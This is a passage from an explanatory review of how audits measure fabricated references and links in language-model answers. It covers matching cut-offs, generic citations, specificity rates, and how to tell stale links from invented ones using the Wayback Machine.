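The choice of cut-off had a large effect on Naser's results. Of the 69,557 references, 41.7% counted as hallucinated with a cut-off of 80, but only 17.4% with a cut-off of 65. The rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.3% to 16.7%. The model ranking also changed, with GPT-5-nano falling from second best to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick rising from fourth to second, although Naser describes the top three as unaffected by the cut-off.

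To see which cutoff was better, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references. It judged all 75 confirmed references in the sample to be real, along with 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that had scored too low for either label. If these proportions hold for the whole set, about 17% of the references were fabricated. This is a rough estimate, because the sample was small and the judge was a language model. But it suggests that the headline rates, which Naser calls conservative, are much too high as a measure of invented papers, because they mostly count real papers with garbled or incomplete details.

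### Checks that use language models

A fixed formula cannot distinguish a harmless abbreviation from a wrong name, so some newer tools search databases for a possible match and then use a language model to compare it with the reference.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) sorts references into three grades. An Exact reference describes a real publication correctly. A Minor one points to a real publication but gets a detail wrong, such as a name or year. A Major one has no sufficiently similar match. The tool can start with arXiv, a large preprint server, and then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, with a web search as a last resort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scores the match from 0 to 10. The team chose the cutoffs between grades, 1.25 and 7.25, by trying different values on 190 practice references.

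The tool has an extra step for working DOIs that lead to unrelated papers, as happened in the mental health study. When an identifier or web search turns up a real paper whose title differs a lot from the cited title, a second model call reviews the evidence before the tool gives a grade.

CiteCheck graded 88.9% of 792 test references correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct on 83.2% with ordinary web search and some worked examples, and on 70.1% with neither. CiteCheck was best at spotting invented papers, with an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cases a tool catches with the share of its flags that are right. Its F1 score for Minor errors was 81.7, because it is hard to tell a wrong detail from an acceptable variation in style.

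These results probably overstate how well the tool works. The test set consisted of real physics references, about two-thirds of which GPT-4o-mini had altered on instruction. Most of the originals are on arXiv, where they are easy to find. References would be harder to check in fields that rely on books, reports or small journals.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks references in stages, using several models and search programs. One model extracts the details of each reference from a PDF. The system compares them with references it has already verified, and if none is similar enough, it searches the web. A judge model checks for inconsistencies, and any reference that fails gets a slower search of Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sources. References that pass an early stage skip the later ones, which saves time and money.

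CiteAudit counts a reference as real only if its title, authors, identifier, venue and year are all consistent with the record, allowing for differences in how names are written and for changes between a preprint and its published version. One inconsistent field makes the whole reference "Fake", so a real paper cited with the wrong journal name falls into the same category as an invented one. In the formula of Zhao, Tang and Qian, a wrong venue lowers the score by at most 0.05 points.

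The published procedure is slightly looser than the strict rule. The formula for the judge model leaves out the year, although the general definition includes it. The system also immediately accepts any reference that is more than 0.92 similar to one already verified. A reference with one wrong author might well be that similar to the correct version, and the system would then accept it without checking the author list.

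CiteAudit correctly classified 96.6% of the references in a test set of real and deliberately altered references, and 94.9% of those in a set from real manuscripts and scholarly records. In the second set, it caught 444 of 467 faulty references but also flagged 149 of 2,889 correct ones, so a quarter of its flags were wrong. GPTZero, a commercial tool, flagged 1,358 of the same correct references. GPT-5.2 flagged 1,379 of them but none of the correct references in the first set, possibly because references in real manuscripts are messier.

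False alarms are a bigger problem when few references are faulty. Suppose a journal runs CiteAudit on 10,000 references, of which 100 are fabricated. At the error rates from the second test, the tool would catch about 95 of the fabricated references but also flag about 510 real ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. In an audit of closed-book answers, where a third of the references may be fabricated, most flags would be correct.

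*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared 13 checkers on the same references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real ones, depending on the checker. Testing whether the DOI worked gave the fewest false alarms, but caught only 21.8% of the faulty references. Letting GPT-5.1 look up references in databases raised the share of faulty ones it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false alarms from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, whereas the people in the mental health study went on to search several other databases.

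Kim and colleagues also found that the best checker depends on the definition of a hallucinated reference. When they changed how they scored real works with inaccurate details, a different tool came first. Their answer is to record six results for every reference instead of one verdict:

- whether the DOI works
- whether the title exists
- whether the authors match
- whether the venue is real and correct
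- whether the entry is complete
- whether the databases agree

Someone who prefers a stricter or looser definition can then recalculate the rate without repeating the search.

### Separating invention from ordinary errors

References written by people can also fail an existence check, because people misspell titles, cite documents that no database covers and use formats that software misreads. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such failures by using papers from before the spread of language models as a baseline. It checks 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

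The check uses only titles. A search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% of the references unmatched. Many of these were not academic works, or the software had extracted their titles badly. After GPT-4o-mini removed references that were unlikely to be academic, 2.33% remained unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

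Some references still had no match, but the researchers did not count all of them as hallucinated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. They treat the earlier level as the normal rate of errors and only the increase as hallucination. If, for example, 100 in every 10,000 references had no match before ChatGPT and 140 have no match now, they would attribute 40 to language models, but they could not tell which 40 by this method.

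By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. The team estimates that papers in these four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

This approach assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed constant without language models. If researchers had started citing more documents that the databases lack, the increase would include those citations too. That is less likely to explain the whole increase, because the rates were higher in fields and manuscripts with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

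The estimate may also be too low. The check ignores authors, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. The team also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another could count as real.

Someone auditing a model's answers has no earlier period to compare with, but can get a similar baseline by running the same check on references known to be real, ideally from the same field. If a share f of those fail, and a share u of the model's references fail, the estimated share of fabricated references is

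h = (u − f) / (1 − f)

If 30% of a model's references fail the check and 5% of the known ones do, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%. This assumes that all fabricated references fail and that the model's real references are as easy to find as the known ones. The model's real references may well be easier to find. In Naser's audit, half of the confirmed references from each model had at least 359 citations, while the typical paper in those fields had between 50 and 100. In that case, the 5% baseline is too high and the estimate is a little too low.

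### A checklist for a reproducible existence check

Most of the disagreements above come from choices that an auditor can make before the search begins and publish with the results:

- Decide which fields must match and how closely. Title and authors are a sensible minimum, because a title alone lets through a real paper with invented authors. If a program does the matching, publish its similarity measure, weights and cut-offs, and test it on titles without their subtitles.
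- List the databases in the order of the search, and say how many must fail before a reference counts as fabricated. Finish with a source outside the article indexes, such as the contents list of the cited journal issue or a library catalogue for books.
- Give the dates of the model's answers and of the searches. Databases add records all the time, so a recent paper may be missing one month and present the next.
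- Use separate labels for references that are correct, real but inaccurate, fabricated and unresolved. Record the result for each field so that others can apply a different definition.
- Treat a document as existing if a publisher's page or library catalogue lists it, even if the full text is behind a paywall. Mark it as unread. If there is no record of it either, label it unresolved unless the full search has shown that it does not exist.
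- Give web pages and other non-academic sources their own label and search for them on the web. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) does this for blog posts, forum threads and pages on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- If an identifier leads to a different paper, record the error and keep searching by title and author.
- Run the check on some references known to be real and report how many fail.
- Have a second person check at least a sample without knowing which model wrote it, and report how often the two agree.

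## How should a reference that names no particular document be counted?

An auditor can run an existence check only on a reference that gives enough detail for a search. Many answers instead support claims with generic citations, which name a body such as the World Health Organization, a family of guidelines ("current guidelines") or a kind of research ("studies") without identifying one document. They differ from unresolved references, which do give enough detail for a search.

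An auditor can leave generic citations out of the hallucination rate, count them as failures, or try to work out which document the model meant. In one 2026 audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro either ties for first place or comes last, depending on this choice.

### How vague a citation can be

Some generic citations are far more useful to a reader than others:

| Citation | What a reader could find | Result of an existence check |
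|---|---|---|
| A standard without its edition, such as "ISO 14044" | One standard, with or without later amendments | Passes, but the version remains unknown |
| A guideline without its year, such as "the European urology guidelines" | Several editions, which may give different advice | Passes, whichever edition the model meant |
| An author and year, such as "Wolfe et al., 2016" | Possibly hundreds of papers | Finds matches, but can't pick one |
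| An issuing body, such as "the FDA" | A website with thousands of documents | Passes, because the body exists |
| "Studies show" | Nothing in particular | Impossible to run |

A reference that names a standard but not its edition is the easiest case, because standards bodies have agreed on what it means. Under the drafting rules of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, published online by Metanorma, a dated reference means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest edition with any amendments. oneM2M, which writes standards for connected devices, makes the same distinction between "specific" and "non-specific" references. But these rules cover references inside standards. A chatbot that mentions ISO 14044, the main standard for life cycle assessment, may be drawing on the 2006 text without the 2017 and 2020 amendments.

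The year matters more for medical guidance, because the advice itself can change. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence and updates its reviews as new trials appear. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 received a different verdict in a later version. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk. An answer that credits "a Cochrane review" on this question could refer to either version.

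Models also differ in which guideline editions they cite. In a small test described in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited mostly 2021 and 2022, and DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent ones. Without the years, a reader could not have seen this difference.

An author and year may look precise without identifying a single publication. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave several models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. Without being asked for sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 89 different author-and-year references, and the team could not tie any of them to one publication. A PubMed search for "Wolfe et al., 2016" returned more than 600 results. The team estimates that finding the right paper takes two to five minutes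 per claim, so tracing all 89 would take about three to seven and a half hours.

When a model names only an organisation, auditors disagree about how much credit to give. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, four chatbots each listed 6 to 10 sources in answer to the first question. Two reviewers rated every list only "partially" verifiable because it gave names without links. One of Copilot's sources was "Reliable medical websites", and only one reviewer took off credit for this when judging the sources' credibility.

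A link can also fail to identify a particular document. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* covers 30 references in answers about prostate cancer, and some of the links led only to an organisation's home page. The team counted only two references as hallucinated. In both cases, the link failed and the team could not find the material by searching. A home page will nearly always pass an existence check, even if no page on the site contains the claim.

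Models often mention "studies" without naming any. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models 16,501 questions and counted certain words in the answers. GPT-4o used the word "studies" in 13,493 answers (82%) but "Cochrane" in only 2, although every question came from a Cochrane review. Some of those answers may have said only that more studies were needed, so the count may overstate how often the model cited studies as a source. Two models with extra training on biomedical papers mentioned Cochrane in more than 2,000 answers each. These mentions are easier to check but not necessarily better, because many of the reviews that models named were a decade old.

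Checking that a cited source exists is useful only if an invented citation could fail the check. A made-up article title can fail because no such article exists. But a model can cite "the FDA" for any claim about medicines and pass, because the agency exists.

### An audit with a category for generic citations

Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, counted generic citations separately. A boy with hypospadias is born with the opening of the urethra on the underside of the penis, and surgery is the only treatment. The study tested how well chatbots answer parents' questions before and after the operation.

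Thirty-four caregivers chose ten questions from a list of 40. In April 2025 the researchers put these questions to the free web versions of five systems: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan, and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system. They asked each question in a new conversation, wording it as a parent's message to a specialist and ending with a request for sources. Clinicians also checked whether the advice was safe.

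Two reviewers looked for every reference in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and CNKI, a database of Chinese academic publications, in that order. They sorted the results into five categories:

- verifiable
- partially verifiable
- fabricated, which included any article they could not retrieve
- guideline-based and nonspecific, for mentions of guidelines without bibliographic details
- no references

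The two reviewers agreed on 80.9% of 157 records (Cohen's kappa 0.702) and settled the 30 disagreements by checking the sources again. The final table contains 176 records, 19 more than were used to measure agreement, and the article does not explain the difference.

| Model | Records | Verifiable | Partially verifiable | Fabricated | Generic | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
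| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

OpenEvidence gave no generic citations. Among the other four systems, 85 of 129 records (66%) were generic and 22 (17%) were fabricated.

Both categories may be slightly too large. The reviewers had no "unresolved" category, so a real document missing from all four databases would have counted as fabricated. The team also removed hyperlinks from the answers it showed to evaluators. If the two reviewers worked from that version, a guideline name that had linked to a particular document would have looked generic. An auditor should save the links before sorting the references.

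### Three rates from the same table

Kang and colleagues divide the number of fabricated references by the number of all records. Two other rates are as easy to calculate from their table. The first divides fabricated references by traceable citations only, meaning those specific enough to search for (verifiable, partially verifiable and fabricated). The second divides by all records but counts generic citations as failures along with fabricated ones.

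| Model | Fabricated, out of all records | Fabricated, out of traceable citations | Fabricated or generic, out of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0/47 = 0% | 0/47 = 0% | 0/47 = 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0/40 = 0% | 0/5 = 0% | 34/40 = 85% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 5/33 = 15% | 5/12 = 42% | 26/33 = 79% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 4/17 = 24% | 4/5 = 80% | 14/17 = 82% |
| DeepSeek | 13/39 = 33% | 13/19 = 68% | 33/39 = 85% |

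OpenEvidence's rate is 0% in every column, but the order of the other four changes. DeepSeek is worst when the denominator includes every record, and Zhipu Qingyan is worst when it includes only traceable citations. Gemini ties with OpenEvidence at 0% in the first two columns but has the highest rate in the last column, less than half a percentage point above DeepSeek's.

The rates in the middle column measure how often a reference turns out to be invented when a reader tries to look it up. This is the most natural thing to ask, but these rates also rest on the fewest citations. Gemini gave only five traceable references in ten answers. A model that invented 30% of its traceable references would still produce five real ones in a row about one time in six, so 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that Gemini rarely fabricates. Zhipu Qingyan's 80% is no more reliable, since it would have dropped to 60%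 if the reviewers had found one more of its references.

The published totals also include "no references" entries, one for Gemini and two for Zhipu Qingyan, which are not citations and should not be in the denominator. Without them, Gemini has 39 citations and Zhipu Qingyan has 15. This hardly affects Gemini's results, but it raises Zhipu Qingyan's combined rate of fabricated and generic citations from 82% to 93%, which moves it from third-highest to highest.

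### Leave them out, fail them or find the likeliest document?

The case for leaving generic citations out is that nobody has shown them to be false. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches find no valid record and the reference contains demonstrably invented details. A missing author or venue is not enough if the remaining details are correct and lead to the work. "According to guidelines" contains no bibliographic details, so it could never count as hallucinated under this rule. Shi and colleagues also distinguish incomplete references from hallucinated ones, although their strict matching rule does not specify how to handle missing details.

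Leaving generic citations out of the fabrication rate keeps the rate's meaning clear, but it lets a model avoid fabrication by being vague. The rosacea audit by Uçar and colleagues had no category for generic citations, so the 14 answers in which Claude gave no specific references seem to have had no effect on its fabrication rate.

The references that remain may also come from the easier questions. In the test of evidence-based medicine, the models gave fewer references for a harder cancer case, and none named a specific guideline. The article explains this as a way of staying accurate. One case cannot establish a pattern, but if models become vaguer when they are unsure, a rate based on traceable references will make them look more reliable than they are.

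Counting generic citations as failures removes that advantage. It also fits the purpose of a citation, which is to let readers find the source and check the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues instruct their judge model to fail a legal reference if its details are too ambiguous to identify one exact source, and give similar instructions for medical guidelines and research papers. The judge checks a year or edition only if the answer gives one, so a model can still benefit from leaving out the date if the source can be identified without it.

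Another step in the same benchmark may reward even vaguer references. Before judging anything, the software extracts the claims that come with a reference. It would probably skip a claim that cites only "studies", so that claim would not count against the model. An auditor who wants to penalise vague references therefore has to check which claims the extraction step discards.

The strict approach also merges two faults, fabricated references and vague ones. By this measure Gemini has a failure rate of 85% in the hypospadias audit, but this is not a fabrication rate, since the reviewers found no invented reference in any of its answers. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, at first separate the two faults, coding fabricated citations as 2A and vague ones as 2D. Their example of a vague citation is "PubMed review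 (no specifics)". But the software drops the letters when it combines the results, so both faults become a 2.

Penalising vagueness may also encourage models to give precise but wrong references. Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim. The model stopped relying on author and year and supplied 415 different numbers. Of these, 35 did not exist, 331 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 49 led to a paper on nerve and muscle diseases. The team considers a number that leads to an unrelated paper worse than no citation, because a clinician who checks whether the number exists will find a real paper and may not notice that it covers something else. The experiment changed the instructions and not the scoring, but developers who train a model to score well on a strict audit could get the same result.

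A specialist may not need a full reference to identify a source, but a patient's parent would. A paediatric urologist knows where to find the European guidelines and which chapter covers hypospadias. A neurologist reading about myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, would probably take "Wolfe et al., 2016" to mean the well-known trial of thymus removal.

The hypospadias study offers some support for this. Twenty-three experts ranked five systems on the reliability of their sources, with 5 as the best score. Gemini's median was 5 and OpenEvidence's was 2, even though most of Gemini's references were generic and all of OpenEvidence's were verifiable. The experts may have been satisfied with a familiar guideline. But they also ranked Gemini's answers above OpenEvidence's overall, where OpenEvidence came last, so they may have trusted the sources of the answers they liked. DeepSeek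 fabricated a much larger share of its references than ChatGPT-4o, but the source rankings for the two did not differ significantly, which suggests that the experts were not looking the references up.

An auditor could instead work out which document the model probably meant, as a specialist would. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from computational linguistics conferences, does this for incomplete references. If the link, identifier or page numbers are missing or don't lead to the paper, the reviewers search the web for the title. They count the reference as hallucinated only if they find nothing, or if the closest paper differs in at least two important details. This gives authors the benefit of the doubt, but it works only because the references have titles to search for, which "NICE guidance", a reference to England's national health guidance body, lacks.

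The more details an auditor has to fill in, the less the result shows about the model. Two auditors may also choose different documents, and the choice can decide whether a claim passes. Suppose a model claims that there is too little evidence on long-term antibiotics for children with repeat urinary infections, and cites only "Cochrane". The 2011 review supports the claim, but the 2019 review does not. An auditor following the convention for standards would use the latest version, but the model may have learned the older one. An auditor who chooses a document should name it in the report and mark the choice as their own.

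Reporting generic citations separately avoids most of these problems because it keeps vague references in the results without counting them as invented. However, readers have to interpret two figures instead of one, and someone still has to decide which references are generic and which are traceable.

### Reporting a specificity rate

The simplest way to report vagueness is a specificity rate, the share of a model's citations that are specific enough to trace:

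s = T / C

Here C is the number of citations and T is the number of traceable ones, including those that turn out to be fabricated. If F is the number of fabricated citations, the fabrication rate among traceable citations is

f = F / T

Multiplying the specificity rate by the fabrication rate among traceable citations gives F / C, the fabricated share of all citations. A model can lower that share either by inventing fewer references or by being less specific. DeepSeek's rates are 49% and 68%, which give the published 33%. If it had replaced half of its traceable references with generic ones and its fabrication rate had stayed the same, the published figure would have fallen to about 17%, even though its references would have been no more trustworthy.

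The table gives both rates for the hypospadias audit, without the three "no references" entries.

| Model | Specificity rate | Fabrication rate among traceable citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47/47 = 100% | 0/47 = 0% |
| DeepSeek | 19/39 = 49% | 13/19 = 68% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 12/33 = 36% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 5/15 = 33% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5/39 = 13% | 0/5 = 0% |

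The results for Gemini and OpenEvidence now differ. OpenEvidence gave 47 references that a reader could look up, none of them fabricated, while Gemini rarely gave any. DeepSeek's references were the most specific among the four general chatbots, but about two-thirds of its traceable ones were fabricated.

Auditors need a clear test of what counts as traceable so that specificity rates are comparable across audits. One option is to give two people the citation and the sentence it supports, and ask each to find the document. If they independently find the same one, or agree on which document is missing, the citation is traceable. The two people should resemble the intended readers, because specialists will recognise sources that patients cannot. For example, an audit of advice for parents should use people without medical training.

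A few other decisions affect the rate:

- Standards and guidelines without a date need their own label if the number or title identifies the document but not the edition. An auditor can then calculate the rate with and without them.
- A link to a home page should count as generic unless the answer also names a document on the site.
- Answers with no citations do not belong in C, but their number should appear separately.
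- If an answer names the same guideline several times, the auditor should decide in advance whether that is one citation or several. Gemini's 34 generic records could represent a few guidelines or many.

A high specificity rate is not evidence that the references are good. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cited only its 415 PubMed numbers, its specificity rate would be 100%. Only 8% of the numbers would fail an existence check, even though 80% led to papers in the wrong field.

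## How can an invented link be told from a dead one?

A model with web search usually gives links where a closed-book model would give bibliographic references. The simplest way to check whether a cited page exists is to open the link, but the link can fail for several reasons. The model may have invented the address, the page may have since disappeared, or the site may be blocking automated requests.

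Real pages disappear often. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* tested nearly a million pages from 2013 to 2023 and found that a quarter were gone by October 2023, including 8% of the pages from that year. About two-thirds of the missing pages had been on sites that were still running, and the rest were on sites that no longer worked at all. The study also found that 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia pages no longer worked. An auditor who treated every failing link as invented would count all of those references as hallucinations.

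### Looking for an archived copy

In their April 2026 audit, Rao and colleagues separate the cases with the Wayback Machine, a collection of dated copies of web pages that the nonprofit Internet Archive maintains. The check has four steps:

1. Request the page with software that presents itself as an ordinary browser. The server replies with a code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found".
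2. Set aside any link that returns code 403, which means that the server refuses access. Academic publishers often send this code to automated visitors even when the page works for readers.
3. Count a link as failing if it returns any other error code, does not connect or takes too long.
4. Search the Wayback Machine for a copy of each failing link from any date. If it has one, the link is stale. If it has none, the link is "hallucinated".

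"Hallucinated" is therefore a label for a failing link with no archived copy. Some links with that label are not inventions.

### Failing links in two sets of questions

Rao and colleagues first applied the check to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English for which other researchers had already collected answers. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report 53,090 links in total, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure may include systems they left out of the analysis.

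| System | Links | Failing | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
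| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Two of these systems are deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question and had a rate of 3.5%. About two-thirds of its failing links had an archived copy.

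Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate links more often than simpler search systems, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. The 10.7% combines the two agents, and nearly three-quarters of their links came from Google's. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for the simpler systems, so the high combined rate reflects Google's agent and doesn't support a conclusion about agents in general.

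The four GPT models together produced roughly 110 failing links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. If many had been real pages that later disappeared, it should have had copies of some. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without basing them on search results. Another possible cause is that the software that extracted links from the answers cut addresses short or added stray characters. An address altered this way would probably fail and have no archived copy.

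The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% failed. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine it was 10.8% overall, but 17.4% for Claude and 5.3% for Gemini.

These rates by field do not measure how often models invent links, because the team does not divide the failing ExpertQA links into stale and hallucinated ones. It also took the links from the source lists that the search tools returned, which may include pages that the answers never cited. The differences between fields may mostly reflect how long web pages last. Medical pages, for example, often move or disappear when guidelines change.

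GPT-5.1's failure rate also depended on how Rao and colleagues counted its links to Reddit, a discussion site that limits rapid automated requests. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of the model's links. The researchers opened some of these individually, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as working, which gave a failure rate of 8.5%. Excluding the Reddit links would have raised the rate to 10.4%, and counting them all as failures would have raised it to 26.7%.

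### Is the hallucination rate too high or too low?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, meaning that the true rates should be at least as high. However, the check can go wrong in both directions:

| Actual state of the link | Result of the check | Effect on the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real page, now gone and never archived | Hallucinated | Too high |
| Working page that failed to connect, with no archived copy | Hallucinated | Too high |
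| Invented address on a site that blocks software | Blocked, so not failing | Too low |
| Invented address on a site that sends code 200 with its error page | Working | Too low |
| Invented address for which the archive saved an error page | Stale | Too low |

A gap in the archive can only make a stale link look hallucinated, according to one of the paper's footnotes. The main text has this backwards, with gaps making hallucinated links look stale, which would lower the hallucination rate.

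Many dead pages have no archived copy. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looks up 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine. Of all the addresses, 26% were dead. That includes 16% with an archived copy and 10% without one, so 38% of the dead pages had no copy. In the general sample of about a million pages, around half of the dead ones had no copy.

An auditor can use such figures to estimate how many "hallucinated" links were once real. Let s be the share of links that are stale, h the share labelled hallucinated, and a the proportion of dead real pages that the archive holds. The total share of dead real pages is then s / a, and the unarchived part of it is s(1 − a) / a. Subtracting that part gives the estimated share of invented links:

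i = h − s(1 − a) / a

With a = 16/26, as in the Internet Archive's analysis, the estimate for Google's deep research agent falls from 13.3% to about 10%. The estimate falls to zero for the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent, so unarchived pages could explain every link from these three systems that the check labelled hallucinated.

This correction is rough because search engines may favour well-known pages, which the archive is more likely to hold. If the archive held 90% of the dead pages, the estimate for OpenAI's agent would be 2.8%. The calculation still shows that 3.5% is not a safe lower bound for OpenAI's agent, but most of the links that Google's agent appeared to invent were probably invented.

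As publishers try to keep their articles out of AI training data, the gaps may grow, and more dead links to their sites may look invented. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including *USA Today* and *The New York Times*, block the crawler that the Internet Archive uses to collect pages. The Internet Archive also lists a May 2026 article about restrictions at more than 340 local news outlets.

Excluding blocked pages can undercount invented links, because some of those addresses may be made up. To judge the risk, Rao and colleagues opened 600 ExpertQA links that had returned neither code 200 nor 404 in an automated browser that loads pages as a reader's would. Of the 383 that had returned code 403, they classed 99.7% as "not dead".

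Only 15.9% of the 383 links loaded a real page, while 83.8% led to a paywall or a page that blocks bots. Such a page shows that the site is running, but it is weak evidence that the link is real, because an invented address on the same site might produce the same response.

Even so, the error is probably modest. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of ExpertQA links returned code 403. If 17% of the links from Google's agent had been blocked, and invented links were as common among those as among the rest, the agent's rate of invented links would rise from 13.3% to 16.0%.

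The browser test also found that 52.3% of 65 links that had failed to connect led to running sites. Connection errors affected about 2.4% of the links from which the team drew its sample, so roughly 1.3% of links may have been wrongly counted as failing, a noticeable part of the overall 8.2% failure rate. The team did not run the browser test on DRBench, the source of its hallucination rates, so the size of this error there is unknown.

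### Comparing links with the search results

The search engine's results are better evidence than an archive. If a cited link is among them, the model did not invent it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, had these results for conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They used nearly the same link check as Rao and colleagues, but looked for an archived copy only when a server returned code 404 or 410 ("gone"). They labelled blocked pages, timeouts and other unclear cases "unknown".

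The team classed 3,482 cited links as hallucinated, but the models had selected 3,387 of these (97%) from search results. These pages more likely existed when the search engine recorded them and later disappeared without an archived copy. Of the links that ChatGPT took from search results, the team labelled 3,190 "hallucinated" and 2,566 "dead". This split fits the Internet Archive's finding that around half of the dead pages in a general sample had no archived copy.

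ChatGPT also gave 8,930 links that were not in its search results. Of these, 89% worked, so a link that a model writes from memory is often real. Only 87, or about one in 1,900 of all the links ChatGPT cited, failed and had no archived copy, although the links that the check could not settle may include more invented ones.

Amani and colleagues also gave 1,000 user prompts to models newer than those in the April study. The share of links the check labelled as hallucinated was 0.2% for GPT-5.3-chat (1 of 534), 0.1% for Grok-4.3 (6 of 4,406) and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (121 of 6,790). Claude's higher rate probably reflects missing archive copies, because all of its links came from search results.

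These rates are far below the 3% to 13% on DRBench. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the prompts were also everyday requests instead of research questions, and failed connections no longer counted as hallucinations. The status of 7% to 12% of each model's links remained unknown.

### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a small program that checks links automatically. As the PyPI page for *urlhealth* explains, it gives each link one of four labels:

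- live, if the server returns code 200
- dead, if it returns 404 and the Wayback Machine has a copy
- likely hallucinated, if it returns 404 and there is no copy
- unknown, for any other code or a failed connection

This is more cautious than the method in the main audit, which counted many of the unknown cases as failures.

The team let three models use the program while answering 435 ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace those that failed and check again.

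| Model | Failing without urlhealth | Failing with urlhealth | Unknown with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final failure rates probably understate the real ones. When the team opened a sample of unknown links in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share was dead after correction, counting those links would add one to two percentage points to each model's rate. The article's detailed results also conflict with the 0.6% reported for GPT-5.1, since they list 0.6% of its links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, or 2.4% in total. That would still be a big drop from 16.0%.

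The comparison may not be entirely fair, either. The links without urlhealth seem to come from the search tools' lists of sources, while those with it are links the models proposed for their answers. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in the main ExpertQA test, compared with 11 in this experiment. Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing fewer links. Having the models select links without urlhealth would have separated the effect of selection from that of urlhealth.

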